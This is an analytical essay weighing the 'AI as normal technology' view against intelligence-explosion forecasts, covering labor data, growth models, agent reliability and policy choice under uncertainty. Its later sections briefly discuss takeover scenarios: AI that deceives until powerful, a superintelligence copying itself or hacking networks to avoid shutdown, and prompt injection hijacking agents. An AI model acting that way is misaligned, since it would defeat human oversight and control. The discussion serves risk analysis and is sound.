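On November 27, Patel published a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil was much more cautious. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he had thought AGI was about three decades away.

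Erdil's two numbers are compatible because he thinks an explosion in the next two years is unlikely but quite possible, and that if it doesn't happen, automation will probably take much longer. A funder who accepts his estimates has reason to plan for both an early explosion and 2040, since there is a one-in-five chance that the most important decisions come before 2029 and a four-in-five chance that no explosion happens by then.

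### The claim that no precursor had appeared

Only a year earlier, El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that none of the conditions for an intelligence explosion had appeared in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea. According to the paper, attempts at AI self-improvement had produced small gains for one or two cycles and then leveled off. Humans had come up with every major new design, and progress had followed smooth trends that depended on how much computing power people supplied. El Louadi concluded that governments should focus on harms they can already observe, such as job losses and concentrated power.

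METR's assessment contradicts part of this. Anthropic's progress has sped up, growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, and AI is probably the main cause. An AI contribution of that size is a precursor of an intelligence explosion, even if no explosion follows. But El Louadi's strictest claim still holds, since no AI has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human direction.

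Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is weak evidence against one, because for nearly all of that time no machine could write a useful research program. El Louadi also cited a fall in yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending rose almost fivefold. Scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. The rise in spending is better evidence. It fits Cotra's view that new ideas are getting harder to find, which could still end the acceleration.

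### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitical forecasting and persuading people to act against their own interests is a test of whether AI will far outperform trained people outside the laboratory too.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not pull clearly ahead of people at forecasting was holding in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI with people on questions about future events, using the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better. The combined forecasts of superforecasters scored 0.081, and the best AI model scored 0.101. The institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Matching them would still be consistent with the prediction. ForecastBench also mixes geopolitics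 with economic data and other subjects, so a model could win overall without being better at predicting elections or wars.

The evidence on persuasion is less favorable to them. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to influence them through online chat. Some persuaders were people who could earn a bonus for succeeding, and the others were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now far out of date. Claude was more persuasive, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost the quiz takers money.

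But the human persuaders were not trained professionals, and little money was at stake. Talking someone out of a quiz answer is much easier than persuading a bank employee to hand over access to the payment system.

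## How fast AI spreads, and how much it disrupts

Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have decades to adapt, because firms, professions and governments are slow to change how they work. The AI Futures Project replies that a few eager adopters could be enough to transform the world, and that the most cautious organizations will not determine how quickly that happens. By late 2026 there was evidence for both views, along with the first detailed data on how AI was affecting jobs.

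### Cautious institutions and eager individuals

Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they attribute much of the delay in adopting newer methods to safety concerns, because complex models can fail in ways that nobody anticipates during testing.

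They also expect slow change in areas where mistakes matter less. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and reorganized the work.

The AI Futures Project points out that a hospital has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff before it can use a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anyone. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures show that institutions often can't stop individuals from using AI. They are weaker evidence of how much medicine or law has changed, because a doctor who tried ChatGPT once may count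 the same as one who consults it about every patient.

The group's larger argument is that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most. In 2025, the group cited a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. Neither figure shows which decisions AI influenced. The evidence is much stronger for AI companies, because METR has since found that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

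The two sides are partly asking different questions. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra accepted that conservative fields such as medicine and law would delay the day when AI replaces the last human worker. She was more worried about where the first explosive consequences would appear, especially from harmful uses that regulation does not slow down. Narayanan predicted that the effects on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies.

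In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan clarified that their argument that AI will spread slowly is about the labor market. Attackers can use AI without waiting for an organization to adopt it, so Kapoor and Narayanan's view of misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Evidence that organizations adopt AI slowly is therefore not a reason to worry less about cyberattacks.

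### How many people use AI, and for how much of their work

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known adoption figures are from August 2024, when 40% of US adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have kept surveying US adults aged 18 to 64. The first two rows below come from Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), and the others from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

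| Measure | Mid-2024 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which AI helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours that AI saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The 2024 figures in the current series are higher than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor quoted, so comparing their range of 0.5% to 3.5% with today's 6.3% would exaggerate the growth.

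Most of the growth in assisted hours came from new users. AI helped with about 15% of a user's working hours in 2024 and 16% in 2026, a rough estimate made by dividing assisted hours by the share of workers who had used AI in the past week. The time saved per assisted hour did not rise, although the models had become far more capable. Workers estimated their own hours, so small changes mean little, but a sudden transformation of office work would probably have produced larger changes.

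AI will help with half of all work hours in about 2061 if the share of assisted hours keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or in about 2035 if it keeps growing by the same percentage each year. Less than two years of data is too little to show which path is right. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* shows a hint of acceleration, with hours saved rising from 1.6% to 2.2% between early 2025 and early 2026 after barely changing in the previous two quarters.

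Bick and his colleagues also asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their tasks AI regularly helps with. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of individual tasks are done with AI by at least half of the workers who perform them.

Both sides can find support in the details. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI, although standard measures of what AI can do predict 61%. The economists point to privacy rules and the harm errors can do in such work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Special education teachers use AI at about twice the predicted rate, and the economists suggest that workers who can choose their own methods often find uses that nobody anticipated. About 80% of chief executives also use AI, but an average across all workers gives them little weight, even though their decisions affect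 many other people.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most influential evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an update of a study first released in August 2025, follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, and compares employment in each group since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

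They found no sign of widespread job loss. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers in the two most exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer jobs than if their employment had kept pace with the other three. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

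Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the missing jobs amount to only about 1% of its total employment. A change of that size could easily go unnoticed in the national unemployment rate, although it matters a great deal to people leaving college.

The shortfall arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they laid more of them off. If AI is responsible, a foundation that retrains laid-off workers would miss most of those affected, who were never hired. Apprenticeships or subsidies for first jobs would reach them better. Base pay changed little, but the records leave out bonuses and stock, which are often a large part of pay in the most exposed occupations.

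Data on how people use Anthropic's Claude give some reason to think AI has contributed to the fall in employment among young workers. Their employment fell mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks over to Claude, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Higher interest rates or the end of a pandemic boom would not obviously produce this pattern.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected the AI explanation, arguing that interest rates had started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and could have discouraged hiring on their own. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that rates affect employment generally but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed occupations. In the August revision, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was still about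 18% after allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. That test may miss the effect of rates on office work, because it measures sensitivity using older rate changes that mainly affected goods-producing industries.

Differences in education are a more serious difficulty. When the economists compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap shrank from 18% to 9%. In another version of their sample it shrank to 6%, a gap that could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI could also have hurt them, since language models are especially good at the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring to a job. The payroll data cannot separate these explanations.

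Employment of young workers in exposed occupations had also risen during the pandemic, by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen by 30 points. About 13 of those points only reversed the earlier rise, which leaves 17 to explain.

The decline may also be much smaller nationally. In a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only 2.2% between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2% in the ADP data for the same period. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms, so some of the decline may be specific to them.

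*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, is more reassuring. They linked survey answers from 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found no significant effect in any occupation two years after ChatGPT appeared, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The results may not hold in the United States, and a study of people who already have jobs can miss those who were never hired. The study also predates the agents of 2026.

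Allwork.Space's *AI Is Changing Work More Slowly Than Leaders Expected* (2026) reports a survey in four countries in which executives expected AI to cut employment by only 0.7% over three years, and by 1.2% in the United States. Employees expected it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

So far, the labor market looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, with limited harm in particular occupations and little change overall. But the gap for young workers was still widening in June, and a larger disruption could begin the same way, with firms leaving jobs unfilled before they start cutting them.

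### What the growth forecasts assume

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, made one of the most cautious in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His method is a multiplication:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. He used early experiments to estimate an average saving in labor costs of 27%. Labor is a little more than half of the cost of the work, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, which is less than 0.1% a year.

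Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same method in *AI and Growth* (2024) but interpreted the evidence differently. Their median estimate was about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth *each year*, roughly ten times Acemoglu's. Assuming that AI is used for a larger share of tasks can account for most of a gap that large. If AI could affect half of all tasks, and using it were profitable for 80% of those, the same 14.4% saving would raise productivity by 5.8% over ten years, or nearly 0.6% a year.

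*The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) used the time people reported saving to estimate that AI had already raised the productivity of the whole workforce by 1.1%, more than Acemoglu expected in a decade. Either his forecast was too low or much of the saved time has not become extra output. Both are plausible, and someone who finishes a report an hour early may not spend that hour working.

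Forecasts of explosive growth assume instead that AI could do workers' jobs. In today's economy, doubling the number of machines without adding workers would increase output by only about a third, because people would become the bottleneck. If AI could do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines, including the computers that run the AI, would double output. The economy could then use the extra output to build more machines without waiting for the population to grow. If AI also did research, each machine would become more productive too.

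*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, examines whether AI automation could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. They thought such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but did not think anyone should be highly confident of it. Physical limits, regulation or a few tasks that AI cannot do might hold growth back.

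The gap between Acemoglu's forecast of a fraction of a percent and forecasts of tenfold faster growth therefore comes mainly from different assumptions about how much human work AI can replace. Acemoglu assumed AI would affect about one task in twenty within ten years, while forecasts of explosive growth depend on AI being able to do nearly all tasks. Both could be right about different periods. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, might expect modest growth for years and then a very sudden change. A funder who treated several years of slow growth as proof that AI is normal technology could be badly unprepared for that change.

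### The personal-assistant test

In their 2025 conversation, Cotra and Narayanan looked for evidence that would show which of them was right. Cotra suggested the release, in 2025 or 2026, of a fairly general personal assistant that worked "out of the box", could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that Narayanan would want to use it. Narayanan replied, "That would definitely be a big shift."

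He then gave a stricter condition, saying it "would significantly change my evaluation" if developers overcame about half a dozen barriers within one to two years, even for just one application. The barriers he named were unreliability, cost, problems with context, and *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page to hijack an agent that reads it.

The first popular candidate was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant by the programmer Peter Steinberger. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, people were using it early in 2026 to send emails, manage calendars, and book and check in to flights. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, was struck by how many people adopted it despite the trouble of setting it up. He also thought prompt injection made it the project most likely to end in a disaster.

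Meta's Muse, which appeared in September, comes much closer. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) recommended that anyone new to AI start with it, and felt no need to study how to write prompts for it. The Week's *Muse* (2026) called it "genuinely impressive". Users downloaded it more than 900,000 times in its first week, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's Muse Is Better at Surveilling Than Helping Me* (2026), a summary of a WIRED review.

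Muse's reliability is less certain. ClawBeat reports that Muse makes fewer errors on the web than earlier agents. The title of The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026) suggests a more mixed experience for a writer who gave it access to email, credit cards and health data. Ecorazzi's *Meta is testing a human backup for its new AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that Meta is testing a "human concierge" to take over when the agent has trouble. If that report is correct, Meta does not yet expect Muse to handle every task without human help.

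A week's trial can't reveal much about rare failures. If an agent completes 97% of its tasks correctly, a reviewer who gives it 20 tasks in a week has a better than even chance of seeing no mistakes. Someone who gives it 20 tasks every week for a year will see about 31. That many mistakes may be acceptable when the agent is buying coffee, but not when it is transferring money.

Muse probably satisfies Cotra's wording, or nearly does, because it is general, easy to start using and popular, and it arrived before the deadline. Whether it meets Narayanan's stricter condition is unclear, because its popularity does not show that Meta has solved prompt injection or made the agent dependable. In July, two months before Muse appeared, Narayanan was still reporting that the reliability of leading models had improved only slightly. Running his team's reliability tests on Muse would give better evidence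 than more week-long reviews.

A clear pass would show that developers can turn a new capability into a dependable product much faster than Narayanan expected. Part of his argument would still hold, because the result would not show that hospitals or courts can reorganize as quickly. A person can hand over holiday bookings without asking a regulator or retraining colleagues.

Narayanan also told Cotra that he would regard it as "really strong evidence" if systems inside AI companies quickly gained authority over broad areas of work, led teams, handled purchasing and moved significant sums of money. METR's assessment of Anthropic established that AI was speeding up research, which falls short of that. But the kind of evidence Narayanan described would bear more directly on the danger Cotra described than any consumer product would, because she worried that companies would use AI for their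 own research long before the public felt its effects.

### Who gains economic power

AI could also concentrate wealth and power while most people keep their jobs. One measure is the *labor share*, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of companies, buildings and machines. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen told Acemoglu that, counting pay in company stock, the US labor share had slipped only from 62% to 60%, and called this "hardly a tragedy". In an economy of about $30 trillion, though, two percentage points is about $600 billion a year.

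Acemoglu replied that automation clearly lowers the labor share within firms and industries, though he conceded the effect on a whole economy is harder to establish. He argued that workers prospered after the Second World War largely because new technology also created new tasks, which now account for 40% to 50% of the work Americans do. Companies have some choice in whether automation creates new tasks. When Japanese and South Korean carmakers brought in robots, they redesigned jobs to give people new tasks, while American carmakers did so much less. Most of this evidence is about earlier machines, so it shows only what AI could do to the division of income.

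Muse is a small example of how AI can strengthen an already powerful company. Meta gives the agent away and promotes it to Instagram and WhatsApp users, an audience few rivals could afford to reach. According to ClawBeat, Muse connects to users' email and bank accounts, keeps a memory that they can edit but not switch off completely, and by default lets Meta use their data for training. OpenClaw's rapid growth shows that an outsider can still attract users, though mostly those willing to install the software themselves. If a few companies' agents end up doing most people's shopping, those companies could influence which businesses get customers, even while unemployment is falling.

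## Setting priorities without knowing whether AI will stay normal

In November 2025, both camps agreed in Asterisk that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be one. Both statements are conditional and neither includes a probability, which is why people who disagree so much about the future could sign them.

The agreement grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where Thomas Larsen, Sayash Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini joined a two-day search for near-term predictions on which the camps strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. Both sides thought early 2029 would probably look much like 2025. None of them would have been very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. The *AI 2027* side has since moved its forecasts much earlier, so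 that part of the agreement may no longer hold.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that strong AGI within the decade would mean their view had failed or stopped being useful. They think their framework might still help if strong AGI arrives gradually, for example in 2050.

A planner who accepts both statements still has to estimate *p*, the probability that strong AGI arrives within the decade. They also have to estimate how much harm each policy would allow if its assumption about AI were wrong.

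### What each mistake would cost

Suppose a government is choosing among three policies. "Transition-first" puts nearly all the available money and staff into helping workers and institutions adapt. "Existential-first" puts nearly all of them into keeping advanced AI under human control. "Mixed" divides them between the two goals. The losses below are invented and measure the harm that would remain under each policy. The losses for strong AGI already account for the chance that people keep control of it.

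| Policy | Loss if AI stays normal | Loss if strong AGI arrives within the decade |
|---|---|---|
| Transition-first | 10 | 100 |
| Mixed | 11 | 80 |
| Existential-first | 14 | 70 |

The expected loss of a policy is (1 − *p*) times its loss if AI stays normal, plus *p* times its loss if strong AGI arrives. This gives

- Transition-first: 10 + 90*p*
- Mixed: 11 + 69*p*
- Existential-first: 14 + 56*p*

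Transition-first has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below about 5%, the mixed policy does when *p* is between about 5% and about 23%, and existential-first does when *p* is above about 23%.

The thresholds come from comparing how much a change of policy adds to the loss in one case with how much it removes in the other. Moving from transition-first to the mixed policy adds 1 if AI stays normal and removes 20 if strong AGI arrives, so it is worthwhile unless the normal case is more than 20 times as likely as strong AGI. Moving from the mixed policy to existential-first adds another 3 and removes another 10, so it requires a much higher *p*.

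Existential-first could also do more damage in a normal world than this table assumes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal, partly by concentrating the market in a few companies. If the loss from existential-first in the normal case is 30 instead of 14, the mixed policy is best until *p* reaches about 66%. Two officials who both put *p* at 40% could therefore choose different policies if they disagree about how harmful strict controls would be in a normal world.

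Forecasts of *p* vary too much to settle the choice, since Lifland and Halstead's November forecast is far above what most of the expert panel's answers imply. But a planner does not need an exact figure. With the original losses, the policy is the same whether *p* is 30% or 90%, so arguing over that difference would waste time.

The table also assumes that a mixed policy gives some of the benefit of each approach. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work in general, because some measures against one danger make the other worse. If the two halves of a mixed policy interfered with each other, the policy might lose 16 in the normal case and 85 in the other case. Existential-first would then be better than the mixed policy in both cases, so splitting the money would never be the best choice.

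### Choosing without a probability

A planner who cannot estimate *p* at all could use *minimax regret*, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. A policy's *regret* is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available policy would have produced in the same circumstances. The planner chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If AI stays normal, transition-first has the smallest loss, 10. The mixed policy loses 11, so its regret is 1. If strong AGI arrives, the smallest loss is 70 and the mixed policy loses 80, so its regret is 10.

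| Policy | Regret if AI stays normal | Regret if strong AGI arrives | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition-first | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Mixed | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Existential-first, losing 14 if AI is normal | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Existential-first, losing 30 if AI is normal | 20 | 0 | 20 |

With the original losses, minimax regret selects the existential-first policy, whose largest regret is 4. If the loss from that policy in a normal world rises to 30, minimax regret selects the mixed policy instead.

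The rule has two serious weaknesses. First, its choice does not depend on *p*, so with the original losses it would select existential-first even if the chance of strong AGI were one in a million. Second, adding an option can change the rule's choice even if the rule does not select the new option. In the version where existential-first loses 30 in a normal world, the rule selects the mixed policy, whose largest regret is 10. A complete halt to AI development could then be added as an option, with a loss of 60 if AI would have stayed normal and 50 otherwise. This lowers the smallest loss in the strong AGI case from 70 to 50, which raises the mixed policy's largest regret to 30. Existential-first still has a largest regret of 20, so the rule now selects it.

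Most planners know something about *p*, even if they can't give a single number. Suppose an official is confident only that it lies between 10% and 50%. With the original losses, the mixed policy is best at 10% and existential-first is best at 50%. Choosing the mixed policy when *p* is 50% adds 3.5 to the expected loss, while choosing existential-first when *p* is 10% adds only 1.7. This difference gives the official a reason to prefer existential-first without treating very unlikely cases as common.

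Regret in this sense is a stricter test than Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" standard, which only requires that a policy help. A government could therefore adopt every no-regret proposal and still be badly prepared. Suppose better incident reporting reduced transition-first's loss in the strong AGI case from 100 to 95. The government would still lose 25 more than under existential-first.

In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan used similar reasoning about individual careers. People who expect AI to replace them within a few years may try to build wealth quickly, before their skills lose value. If AI instead amplifies what skilled people can do, they will have missed perhaps the best time in history to acquire those skills. The opposite mistake is also harmful, because someone who spends five years mastering work that AI then takes over may end up without savings or a job.

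### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting probabilities of AI catastrophe into calculations like these. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it:

- **Induction** uses the record of similar past events, called a *reference class*. A car insurer can look at accidents among drivers in the same city, and its estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers it includes.
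- **Deduction** uses a reliable model of how the event comes about. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often a huge one occurs.
- **Subjective judgment** relies on the forecaster, who may have a good record but cannot fully explain the number.

Human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent and no established model, so estimates of its probability rest on subjective judgment and vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, an AI expert near the high end of the experts' range gave an estimate at least 100 times that of a superforecaster near the low end of the superforecasters' range.

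A good record on other questions would not show whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know an event's true probability, but one of them never reports anything below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet with one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better, and with the Brier score, about a trillion.

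Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. They call a risk *speculative* if it may really be zero and further research could show whether it is. They put catastrophic misalignment in this category, along with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements showed which. They don't classify nuclear war as speculative. An analyst who gives it a 10% chance over the next decade is mostly expressing uncertainty about decisions and accidents that haven't happened yet, and more observations would probably not remove that uncertainty.

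Their example of misalignment is a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory. They therefore think research and experience can show whether the assumptions behind the fear of misalignment hold for real systems. A system that behaved well only until it gained power would be harder to catch, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for.

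If research could settle whether a risk is real, that is a reason to fund it. With the invented losses and a *p* of 10%, the mixed policy has an expected loss of 17.9. A government that could find out in advance which case it faced would choose transition-first nine times in ten and existential-first once, for an expected loss of 16. That reduction of 1.9 is almost twice the loss that the mixed policy adds in a normal world. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making it a major policy goal to reduce uncertainty, through research on risks, monitoring of how people use AI and joint projects between researchers who disagree.

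Their objection to probabilities applies to some parts of the table more than others. The probability *p* is a forecast of a milestone, and they think forecasters can usefully predict clearly defined milestones. They are much more doubtful about estimates of the chance that strong AGI would cause a catastrophe, and that chance helps determine the losses of 70, 80 and 100. They also confine the objection to public policy, because a democratic government owes its citizens a justification for limiting their freedom. They say such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, which would include a foundation.

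### Nuclear war and the early days of COVID-19

The AI Futures Project replied that there is no real line between speculative and other risks. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter above 40%. In another exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. Forecasters can start from the historical rate of one nuclear conflict in 80 years, but nobody would keep using that rate after a leader announced an attack on live television. Someone who knew the whole future would put either kind of risk at 0% or 100%.

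This weakens the distinction but does not remove it. The essay on probabilities had already conceded that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. Nuclear weapons, wars and near misses have existed for decades, while nobody has seen a strong AGI, and a factor of ten is much smaller than a factor of 100. But a difference of degree cannot justify counting one risk and leaving the other out.

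The AI Futures Project also pointed out that several of the harms Narayanan and Kapoor rank first would fail the same test. Nobody has a precise model of how AI will affect social trust, and AI could improve it. The group still thinks erosion of trust is worth worrying about, and says misalignment should be treated the same way.

Its other example is from the first weeks of COVID-19. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new virus. "Growthers" projected the growth in infections forward and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" distrusted such projections because the world usually doesn't change that quickly. Cowen was unsure which group was right, but he was increasingly worried. The AI Futures Project argues that people should have acted on their best guess at the time, because certainty would have come too late. It accuses those who dismiss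 speculative risks of acting as if they were certain of safety when they are only very uncertain.

The group chose COVID-19, an example in which the worriers were right, though it acknowledges others in which they were wrong, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. COVID-19 was also a more familiar danger than strong AGI, since the virus was already killing people and there had been many earlier pandemics. The example still shows that a person can have good reason to prepare before anyone can defend an exact probability.

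Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject limits on AI development and adopt measures that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. A reader of *AI as Normal Technology* objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that limiting development would be a mistake, and that policies should also help if the risk is high.

Their answer is mainly that the burden of proof falls on people who want the state to restrict others on the basis of a high estimate. Opponents of the restriction do not have to prove a low one. This is a reasonable principle for a law that bans a type of model, but it has much less force against a research grant, which restricts nobody. A foundation that spends its own money on control research only needs to think that this is a better use of the money than the alternatives.

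### How far ahead to plan

Narayanan and Kapoor also limit how far ahead they plan. Their essay describes a world with advanced but controllable AI. They see no need to describe what follows, because they reject the idea of a sudden takeoff and expect to understand the next stage better once that world arrives. In their September 2025 guide, they accepted that parts of their framework may eventually need revision, but placed this too far ahead for anyone to usefully prepare for.

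They give no date for that limit. The AI Futures Project guessed from their comparison with the Industrial Revolution that they might mean 50 to 100 years, and argued that preparation could be worthwhile even then. It listed four problems that people now wish earlier generations had tackled: climate change, government debt, antibiotic resistance, and unaffordable housing. A country that had kept building nuclear power stations, for example, would find it much easier to cut emissions today.

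In these four cases, though, the useful action was fairly clear in advance. Someone in 1980 who wanted cheaper housing in 2025 could have supported building more houses, but it is less clear what anyone then should have done about the safety of language models. Narayanan and Kapoor's limit makes the most sense for preparations that depend on the design of a future system.

One calculation can combine the two sides' arguments. Suppose solving a problem in 2050 would cost $10 billion, and $1 billion of work today would make that spending unnecessary if the work still applies then. Starting now is worthwhile if the chance that it will still apply is above 10%. Research on how one current model represents its goals might have a 2% chance of still applying in 2050, so it would not be worth starting now. Training officials to audit powerful AI might have a 30% chance, so it would be worth starting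 now, even though the problem is just as far away. The calculation leaves out interest on the money, which would favor waiting, and the possibility that strong AGI arrives before 2050, which would favor starting now.

On November 10, 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a nonprofit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). One of its four subjects is how to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, to get early warning of its effects. They still expect AI to spread slowly, but they are now preparing to detect the kind of development that they saw little need to plan for in their 2025 essay.

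### Waiting for a checkpoint

An early warning would be especially valuable if people could safely wait for it, and *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) argues that they mostly can. An AI depends on people to mine metals, build chip factories, run power stations and lay cables. It could do without them only if machines did all of this work, and people would have a chance to stop at each major step toward that point. Similarly, a government would have to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction before an AI could take control of them. Richards and colleagues call these steps "natural checkpoints" and expect them to give early notice that the danger is becoming more credible. In the meantime, they support some research on extinction but do not want it to be a global priority.

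Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning in steps:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several distinct checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons and failing to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
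4. People can therefore prevent the catastrophe by making good decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence. Such a system might earn money on financial markets, hack military networks or copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This argument depends largely on defining superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything, including persuasion and planning. A real system might be very good at hacking but still need years to replace the workers in a chip factory.

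People may also pass a checkpoint because they want to. Companies are already trying to automate mines, warehouses and power plants because automation saves money. An automated economy could appear without anyone being deceived, and no single factory would look like the place to stop. The argument shows that people will have opportunities to intervene, but not that they will take them.

Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, though it requires people to recognize a dangerous system and agree not to build it. Dangerous systems are hard to recognize because models sometimes gain abilities their developers didn't predict, and tools for examining models can produce plausible but wrong explanations. METR, for example, could say only that Anthropic's mid-July models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Agreement is also difficult,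 since a company that stops may lose business to one that continues. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, but no leading laboratory joined.

In September 2026, Narayanan proposed a more specific checkpoint. He thinks people can stay in control as AI does more of the research, provided they keep enough points of oversight and invest in understanding the process. He thinks they could lose control with "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI runs the whole process without them. He considers this a better target for regulation than how much computing power a developer uses. He also quoted OpenAI's statement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely".

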